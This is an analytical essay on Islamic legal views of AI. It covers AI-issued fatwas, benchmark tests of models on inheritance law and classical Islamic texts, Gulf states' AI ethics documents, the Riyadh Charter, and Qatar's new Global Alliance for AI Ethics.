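Some jurists have found legal grounds for allowing machines to give fatwas. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, a study from a Palestinian university, permits robots to deliver fatwas because they merely relay them. This reasoning works for a robot that repeats a mufti's existing ruling, but it is much less convincing for a chatbot that composes a new answer each time.

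AbuTaleb and colleagues reply to the argument from access by ranking the interests involved. They class easier access to guidance as an improvement rather than a necessity, and argue that a late fatwa rarely threatens a community's faith, while wrong guidance undermines the religion itself. But this compares a wrong answer with a late one, and by their own account many people would get no answer. Those people will probably guess, ask a relative, or believe the first website they find. The Yaqeen paper doesn't try to answer the empirical question of whether a good AI system would mislead them more often than these alternatives.

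Their second reply is that permission could do harm over time even if individual answers were accurate. People might stop seeking out living scholars, and Islamic legal thought might drift towards whatever opinions dominate the training data. This argument is harder to test, but it would also apply to a very accurate system, perhaps more strongly, because people would have less reason to go elsewhere.

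Governments have tried AI fatwas with mixed results. *Chat GPMufti*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United Arab Emirates dropped its Virtual Ifta programme within two years as it turned to business uses of AI. Religious leaders in Iran describe AI as another tool for Islamic leaders. Egypt announced a project for an AI-enhanced fatwa system in January 2020, which does not necessarily conflict with Dar al-Ifta's ruling, since muftis could use such a system themselves. Ayyad's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) likewise treats AI as an assistant to scholars, and presents a Cairo Charter for Fatwa and Artificial Intelligence to govern its use.

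### CILE's inheritance tests

CILE's scholars have done more than most of their peers to measure what AI systems can do. Ghaly leads a project, funded by Qatar's research council from April 2024 to April 2027, to build a language model for Arabic sources in Islamic studies. CILE's *Transforming Islamic Studies in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) calls it IslamGPT 1.0. The team plans to label every paragraph of each source with details such as its author, discipline and historical context, and to base the model's answers on those labelled documents to reduce fabricated content. The team, which includes Rashwani and al-Khatib, has also published tests of existing systems, which are its clearest results so far.

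Two of the tests are competitions on inheritance law, where the Qur'an gives many relatives fixed fractions of an estate. Suppose a woman dies and leaves only a husband and two full sisters. The husband's share is 1/2 and the sisters' joint share is 2/3, so together they are owed 3/6 + 4/6 = 7/6, which is more than the whole estate. Most jurists solve this with *ʿawl*, or proportional reduction. They keep the ratio of 3 to 4 but divide the estate into seven parts, so the husband gets 3/7 and the sisters 4/7, or 2/7 each. If she left 42,000 dirhams, he receives 18,000 instead of 21,000, and each sister receives 12,000 instead of 14,000.

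To answer an inheritance question, a system has to work out who inherits, exclude relatives blocked by closer ones, assign the fractions, and correct them if they don't add up to one. The first competition used multiple-choice questions. *QIAS 2025* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025) reports a best score of 97.2% on inheritance, from a small Qwen3 model that one team had trained for the task. A combination of OpenAI's o3 and two Gemini 2.5 models scored 92.7%. Fanar, an Arabic model that the organisers used as a baseline without special training, scored 51.5%. The top score in a separate contest on general Islamic knowledge was 93.7%.

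The second competition required systems to show their working. Sixteen teams used MAWARITH, a dataset of 12,500 cases in Arabic. Bouchekif, Eltanbouly and colleagues (2026), in *QIAS 2026*, scored each stage separately, from identifying the heirs to the final division, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best system scored 0.935. It used a Qwen model with about nine billion parameters and looked up similar cases before answering. One team scored 0.84 with GPT-5.4 Thinking by prompting alone. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so that figure is out of date.

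These scores are less impressive than they look because most of the cases are easy. Of the 500 test cases, 39 need proportional reduction like the example above, and five need the opposite correction, which shares out a surplus. If each case counts equally, a system that solved every easy case and scored zero on the other 44 would still score about 0.91.

The dataset's answers also came from an online inheritance calculator, and experts then added explanations. So conventional software could already do the legal arithmetic. The 2026 runner-up used a language model only to read the question and list the heirs, left the rest to a rule-based program, and scored 0.931. That is probably the sensible way to build such a tool. Of the tasks in Islamic law, inheritance is about the least like a mufti's work, since the answer follows from fixed rules once the facts are clear.

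Jurists disagree even here, but MAWARITH accepts only the majority opinion, a limitation that Bouchekif and colleagues acknowledge. Twelver Shia law rejects ʿawl, as did Ibn ʿAbbās, a companion of the Prophet. On their view, the husband in the example keeps his full half and the sisters share the other half. A system that gave this answer would lose marks on MAWARITH, even though the answer would be correct for a Twelver Shia family.

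### Machines against professors

IslamicTurathBench covers much more than inheritance. It has 3,465 questions from 35 works in seven fields, including theology, Sufism and the life of the Prophet. Some questions are multiple choice, some are about a passage that the system can read, and others are open questions that it must answer from memory.

Gaben and colleagues tested ten systems between December 2025 and March 2026. Google's Gemini-3-Pro scored highest, with 0.889 out of 1, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with 0.826. Fanar-Sadiq, a system built for Islamic questions, scored 0.746, so specialising didn't make up for a weaker model. The ten systems averaged 0.843 when given the passage but only 0.574 without it. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which would probably score higher.

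Three professors of Islamic studies also answered 148 of the questions, without looking anything up:

| Type of question | Three professors | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.884 | 1.000 | 0.870 |
| With a passage | 0.632 | 0.928 | 0.917 |
| From memory | 0.748 | 0.771 | 0.667 |
| All 148 questions | 0.754 | 0.900 | 0.818 |

Gemini's overall lead comes mostly from the passage questions. On questions answered from memory, it was only slightly ahead, and GPT-5.1 was behind. Strangely, the professors did worse with the text in front of them than without it. Perhaps they wrote short answers and lost marks for leaving things out. They were also working outside their specialities, and Gaben and colleagues describe them as a generalist baseline, not the best that experts can do.

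There are other reasons for caution. A researcher used an earlier Gemini model to draft questions, though humans chose the passages, edited the drafts and made the final decisions. Models from Google and OpenAI also graded the systems' written answers, and might favour answers from related models. Such bias can't explain Gemini's perfect multiple-choice score, since grading those questions required no judgment. All six works behind the questions on practical law belong to the Shāfiʿī school, one of the four main Sunni schools, so a good score there is weak evidence of performance on the other three.

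Still, these results make it hard to defend Dar al-Ifta's general claim that AI doesn't know the authoritative sources. They don't affect its requirement that a mufti be an accountable Muslim, because a higher exam score doesn't make anyone a mufti, and the professors didn't lose any authority by scoring 0.754. The table will persuade people who think a fatwa is only information, but not those who agree with Ayyad that it is a trust.

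How systems behave when they are wrong matters more for al-Khatib's concern about trust. Gaben and colleagues asked each system how confident it was in its written answers, and average confidence was consistently higher than average quality. On questions it answered from memory, GPT-5.1's confidence was 0.247 too high on the same scale from 0 to 1. A user who relied on that confidence would trust many answers they shouldn't.

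Real questioners also get things wrong, and a mufti has to notice. Elmahjub and colleagues gave nine models questions containing false assumptions about Islamic law. Six of the nine accepted the assumption more than 40% of the time, and the worst did so 86% of the time. Showing the models a few worked examples first made them slightly more likely to accept it. They published these results in early 2026, and newer models may well do better. But CILE's tests mostly use clear questions with agreed answers, so they wouldn't reveal this failure.

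*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) compared models on rulings from the four Sunni schools and found a trade-off between assertiveness and caution. It argues that declining when a model can't answer well can matter as much as answering correctly. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Polash and Ullah, 2026) recommends using generative AI for introductory learning and checking anything further against the sources and with a qualified scholar. Ayyad gives similar advice, but the Muslims who most need an answer from a machine often have no scholar to check it with.

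## Gulf governments and CILE's route into international AI governance

Gulf governments have written their own AI ethics documents, which are mostly advisory. *AI Governance in the GCC States*, a study of the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), calls this approach "soft regulation" because the governments prefer strategies and ethical principles to binding rules. The principles closely resemble those of the Rome Call. Some of the documents invoke Islam, but even those rarely base their arguments on it.

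### What Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar have published

The most detailed documents are Saudi. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) set out seven principles in *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2023), or "Principles of AI Ethics": fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability. The introduction cites the kingdom's commitment to human rights, its cultural values and international standards, but doesn't mention Islam. The principles probably come closest to doing so under "humanity", which refers to "fundamental human rights and cultural values" in the English wording given in Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*. Those values are presumably Islamic in Saudi Arabia, but a foreign company could read the phrase without realizing that.

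SDAIA also sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, much as the European Union does, and says that those at the highest level, such as systems that exploit children, are not allowed. But registration is optional, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reports that Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific law. A draft Responsible AI Policy would require developers to design for privacy, transparency and safety. SDAIA consulted on it in April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation*.

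In the same month SDAIA published a national framework for managing AI risks, which does start from Islam. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* lists the Islamic values behind it as justice, transparency, protecting rights, human dignity and doing no harm. SDAIA draws from these values the same seven principles it had earlier based on human rights and international standards, so starting from Islam seems not to have changed the principles.

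In the practical part of the framework, an organisation rates the likelihood and the impact of a harm from 1 to 4 each and multiplies the two. A catastrophic threat to public safety with a yearly chance below 1% scores 1 × 4 = 4, which counts as medium risk. An unlikely harm of medium impact gets the same score (2 × 2). A jurist who held that preventing harm comes before securing benefits might well treat the possible catastrophe more strictly. That would be a real Islamic contribution to risk management, but it would need an argument about the scoring, which the framework's opening list of values doesn't provide.

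The UAE leaves religion out of its AI policy documents altogether. The UAE Government's *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises twelve principles, including safety, privacy, human oversight and "peaceful coexistence with AI", and appeals to social standards, international treaties and local law. The UAE AI Office's *AI Ethics Principles and Guidelines* are part of a "toolkit of self-governing nature", and the same office's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool* says that nobody will audit or check the results for now. The government has a Fatwa Council and close ties to the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, but it seems to use these religious advisers for diplomacy between religions and to write its technology policy separately.

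Qatar has a national AI strategy, and its newest ethics document is a charter solely for the use of AI in humanitarian work. Maryam al-Misnad, the minister of state for international cooperation, launched it on 5 December 2026. The charter has seven principles and sets minimum standards, including protection for the data of people who receive aid. In the speech reported by Al-Arab's *وزير الدولة للتعاون الدولي تدشن الميثاق الأخلاقي لاستخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), al-Misnad argued that when these tools make mistakes, refugees, children and other vulnerable people are harmed and are the least able to object. She used no religious language, though a Muslim jurist could easily have made the same argument. The partners include the United Kingdom and Qatar University, which is separate from HBKU.

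The GCC also has a manual on AI ethics, which Bahrain adopted in July 2025. According to the Information & eGovernment Authority's *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025), the manual calls for AI to respect human dignity, "Islamic principles" and the Gulf's identity. Its core principles are the familiar ones of human autonomy, safety, non-discrimination and privacy. Bahrain expects compliance with the manual under its national policy, so the manual has more force there than a guide usually has.

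### The Riyadh Charter

The widest agreement is the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World. The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), an intergovernmental body based in Morocco, prepared the charter and launched it with SDAIA in September 2024. All 53 member states approved it, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025), but their approval didn't make it law in any of them.

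ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024) explains why Muslim countries needed another charter when so many already existed. ICESCO argues that international organisations present their principles as universal but ignore local cultures, keep the principles too abstract, and don't separate public from commercial uses of AI. It wanted a "local universal", meaning principles that come from the Islamic world but that people elsewhere could accept. This is an attractive middle position between the Vatican's shared text and CILE's work within one tradition.

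In the 2024 plan, ICESCO proposed a principle of "truth and authenticity", which would require assessing whether an AI system contributes to human knowledge as well as whether people can understand how it works. It also listed virtues that developers and users should have, such as wisdom and competence, which would suit Abdelnour's ethics of character. But when ICESCO and SDAIA agreed in December 2025 to put the charter into effect, ICESCO's notice (2025) listed the same seven principles as Saudi Arabia's own document. If that list is complete, the charter leaves out the plan's most original ideas.

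Even the 2024 description of the principles cites no verse, jurist or legal maxim. ICESCO names mostly international models, including the guidelines of the European Commission, the OECD and UNESCO. The principles can fairly be called Islamic in the sense that Muslim governments chose them and find them compatible with their values, but they don't show how an Islamic argument would lead to a different rule.

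Claims that religious scholars have endorsed the charter also need some care. ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, presented it at the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's session in Doha in May 2025, and ICESCO (2025) reported "significant acclaim" from senior scholars. AlMalik is a member of the academy and chaired the committee that drafted the session's decisions. *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), a reprint that lists ICESCO and SDAIA as its authors, says in its abstract that scholars and policymakers have "widely recognized and endorsed" the charter. ICESCO has since launched an AI index for the Islamic world, which Leaders MENA describes as one of the main projects to come out of the charter.

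Neither CILE nor any of its scholars appears in ICESCO's account of the principles and consultations, the introduction to the Saudi principles, the UAE's summary of its charter, the Bahraini announcement or Al-Arab's report on the humanitarian charter. ICESCO consulted officials, academics and AI experts at workshops in Oman and Morocco, and set up its own chair in AI ethics at an Omani university. Official documents often leave out the people who advised on them, so a CILE scholar may have helped somewhere without credit. The most likely place would be Qatar's national guidance on AI, and CILE's absence from the other documents is not evidence about whether a scholar contributed there.

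### Whether the wording should be religious

Gulf governments don't seem to have openly defended religiously neutral wording, but their stated aims suggest a case for it. SDAIA presents its work as aligned with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 countries supported, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Supports Saudi Arabia’s Leadership in Shaping Global AI Ethics*. The UAE Government's *UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy* aims to make the country a hub for AI through international cooperation. A foreign company can follow a rule on privacy or bias without learning any Islamic law. Most residents of the UAE and Qatar are foreign nationals, and many of them are not Muslim. A government that wrote religious rules would also have to choose between schools of Islamic law.

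The reply is that this leaves a large body of legal reasoning unused. A project described in Hamad Bin Khalifa University's *Artificial Intelligence and Challenges of Societal Empowerment in the Gulf States* proposed giving Gulf policymakers strategies for AI that are "rooted in Islamic principles". Such strategies might help them settle questions of liability. SDAIA's principle of accountability calls for clear roles and human oversight, but a hospital also needs to know who pays when an AI tool that nobody can explain injures a patient. Ghaly and his colleagues have worked through that question using classical rules on consent and incompetent doctors.

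This reply is probably strongest in Saudi Arabia, where judges apply Islamic law and could use those classical rules in a malpractice case regardless of the ethics principles. Doctors and developers would rather know the rule before someone gets hurt, which weakens the defence that neutral wording loses nothing because judges can supply the Islamic reasoning in court.

### From a Doha conference to a UN meeting

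CILE came to international attention through its university, HBKU, and the Qatari government. In September 2025 HBKU held a two-day conference on AI and "diverse moral traditions", covering six areas from healthcare to finance. One debate was about how international humanitarian law applies to AI systems that support decisions in armed conflict. Hamad Bin Khalifa University (2025) said the recommendations called for moving beyond a "mainly Western-dominated conversation". The press release doesn't mention CILE, but CILE's director made much the same argument in Geneva soon afterwards.

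In July 2026 Qatar's communications minister, Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, announced the Global Alliance for AI Ethics (GAAIE) at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Gulf Times' *Qatar announces launch of the Global Alliance for AI Ethics* (2026) describes the alliance as an HBKU initiative. Ghaly is its co-chair.

Qatar Foundation's *Global Alliance for AI Ethics hosted by QF’s HBKU launches in Geneva* (2026) says that the alliance launched "on the margins" of the Dialogue and that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies supported its roundtable. The alliance hopes to draw up a plan for working with that office and other institutions. Support for a side event is useful, but it isn't an endorsement of the alliance's views and doesn't give the alliance a formal role in UN decisions.

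In Qatar News Agency's *HBKU*, Ghaly argues that the alliance is needed because the global debate on AI ethics works as a "Western-centric echo" and leaves major civilisations "digitally marginalized". The alliance wants a "polycentric" debate shaped by several traditions. This case combines a fairness argument, that people who have to live with AI should have a say in its rules, with a quality argument, that systems built from a narrow range of sources will serve other people badly.

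CILE has some evidence for the argument about quality. The systems in IslamicTurathBench did much better when given a passage to read than from memory, which suggests that they hadn't learned the classical texts well. This result doesn't show that their values are Western, because a model could recall every book of Islamic law and still refuse, flatter or advise as its developers trained it to. Rashwani was worried about that possibility.

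HBKU adds that the debate is too "prohibition-focused" and should encourage innovation. That criticism doesn't follow from the complaint about Western dominance. Muslim scholars have also issued prohibitions, such as those on AI fatwas and humanoid robots, so giving them a larger part in the debate could easily lead to more prohibitions. The emphasis on innovation sounds closer to Gulf economic policy than to anything in Ghaly's scholarship.

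### An observatory and an archive

The alliance has announced two main projects. The Global AI Ethics Observatory is supposed to audit AI systems independently, score them on ethics and compare them. The Global Heritage AI Project would coordinate the digitisation of neglected cultural and scholarly archives, along with material in languages with little AI training data. HBKU includes Arabic among those languages.

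The heritage project is the simpler of the two and fits CILE's existing work labelling Islamic texts. If models answer badly because they lack sources, digitised sources should help, but AI companies would still have to use them. Whoever selects the archives would also influence which opinions a model learns. For example, a collection of mostly Sunni legal manuals would not improve answers for Twelver Shia users.

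Ethical scoring is harder because it needs an agreed standard. Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell a woman whether her divorce is valid and sends her to a scholar. Egypt's Grand Mufti would presumably approve, but a reviewer who cared most about access might mark the chatbot down, particularly if the woman had no scholar nearby. The observatory could publish a separate score for each tradition, which would respect their differences but give developers several targets. It could also combine the scores, but someone would then have to decide how much each tradition counts, which would reopen the argument about who speaks for whom.

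Keeping the observatory independent will also be difficult. The alliance's host, HBKU, would have an interest in some of the results because its computing institute develops Fanar, the Arabic model. There is at least one encouraging precedent, since CILE's scholars helped publish the inheritance test in which Fanar scored far below the leading entries.

In its launch announcements, the alliance mentions a newly appointed advisory board but doesn't name the board's members, any member organisations or any funders. It invites universities, civil society groups and policymakers to join. No audit, archive or collaboration plan appears to have come out since July. That isn't a sign of failure, since five months is a short time for a project of this size, but so far the alliance consists mostly of plans.

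### Whether the alliance serves Qatar

The alliance clearly benefits Qatar. A state-backed university hosts it, a minister announced it, and the state news agency praised it. Qatar's government counted the launch among the "key outcomes" of its participation in the UN Dialogue. Qatar News Agency's *GAAIE* also presents the alliance as evidence of the country's growing role in digital governance and as a way to attract companies and support startups.

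The same article gives the alliance a rather different purpose from Ghaly's. Mohammed Saeed Al Saqtri, the technology expert it quotes, wants common standards that work across borders, as in civil aviation. Companies would assess risks before launching a system, and countries would recognise each other's checks. These proposals are sensible but don't depend on any moral tradition, and one of Al Saqtri's models is the European Union's AI Act. Ghaly wants more traditions to shape the rules, whereas Al Saqtri mainly wants the rules to differ less between countries. The alliance could perhaps do both, by agreeing on procedures and leaving room for different values, but it hasn't explained how.

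In the alliance's defence, Middle East AI News' *Qatar launches Global Alliance for AI Ethics at UN* suggests that a university is better placed than a ministry to bring different groups together. That seems right up to a point, since a foreign academic or charity may find it easier to work with HBKU than with a government department. A country can also gain prestige from a project that is worth doing anyway, and Western governments sponsor AI ethics for mixed motives too. But the minister's role in the launch makes the university look close to the state.

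The observatory would defend itself better by examining something that embarrasses its hosts. Reham Hosny's subject at CILE's winter school, Arab governments' use of AI for surveillance and censorship, would be a good test. So far the alliance has criticised Western dominance and "techno-commercial solutionism", which carries no risk for Qatar. Outside reporting would also help. Most accounts of GAAIE come from HBKU, Qatar Foundation or the state news agency. Gulf Times printed the agency's copy, and Middle East AI News credits the agency as its source.

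Qatar Foundation gives a platform to people who disagree about religion and AI. On 15 October 2026, its production Doha Debates held a town hall called "Should AI be shaped by faith?". The speakers were the AI philosopher Yaqub Chaudhary, the Catholic canon lawyer John Paul Kimes and the transhumanist Max More. Sheriff (2026), in *Faith, morality and AI*, does not link any of them to CILE.

Amjad Atallah, who runs Doha Debates, told Sheriff that the discussion raised three difficulties: who chooses the values of a technology that everyone uses, whether it can be neutral between people with different beliefs, and whether AI should only retrieve knowledge or also act as a trusted mentor. Students from Qatar challenged the speakers, and the organisers didn't try to reach agreement. GAAIE's plans deal mostly with the choice of values and much less with the mentor question. CILE's scholars have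 firmer views on that question, since Rashwani and al-Khatib would both leave the final moral or legal judgment to people.

### How much influence CILE has had

CILE's influence is easiest to see in its teaching, through the master's degree and the winter school with Cambridge, and in its research. Teams in the second inheritance competition used a dataset that CILE's scholars helped create. This is probably better evidence of influence than citation counts, because the teams had to build something with the dataset.

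Any effect on policy is much harder to find. Ghaly heads GAAIE, which gives CILE access to officials, but access alone doesn't show that CILE has changed any rules. The WISH report's proposal for collective liability offers a fairly clear test. If a Gulf health ministry created such a scheme and cited the report, CILE could reasonably claim some credit.

For AI developers, the competitions are again the best evidence, though only for small specialised systems. A small model trained for the task got the best score in the first competition, so CILE's material can improve a model when its developers train for that task. The published scores for Gemini and GPT don't show that Google or OpenAI has done so. Fanar's developers may be easier to persuade, since they work at the same university as CILE.
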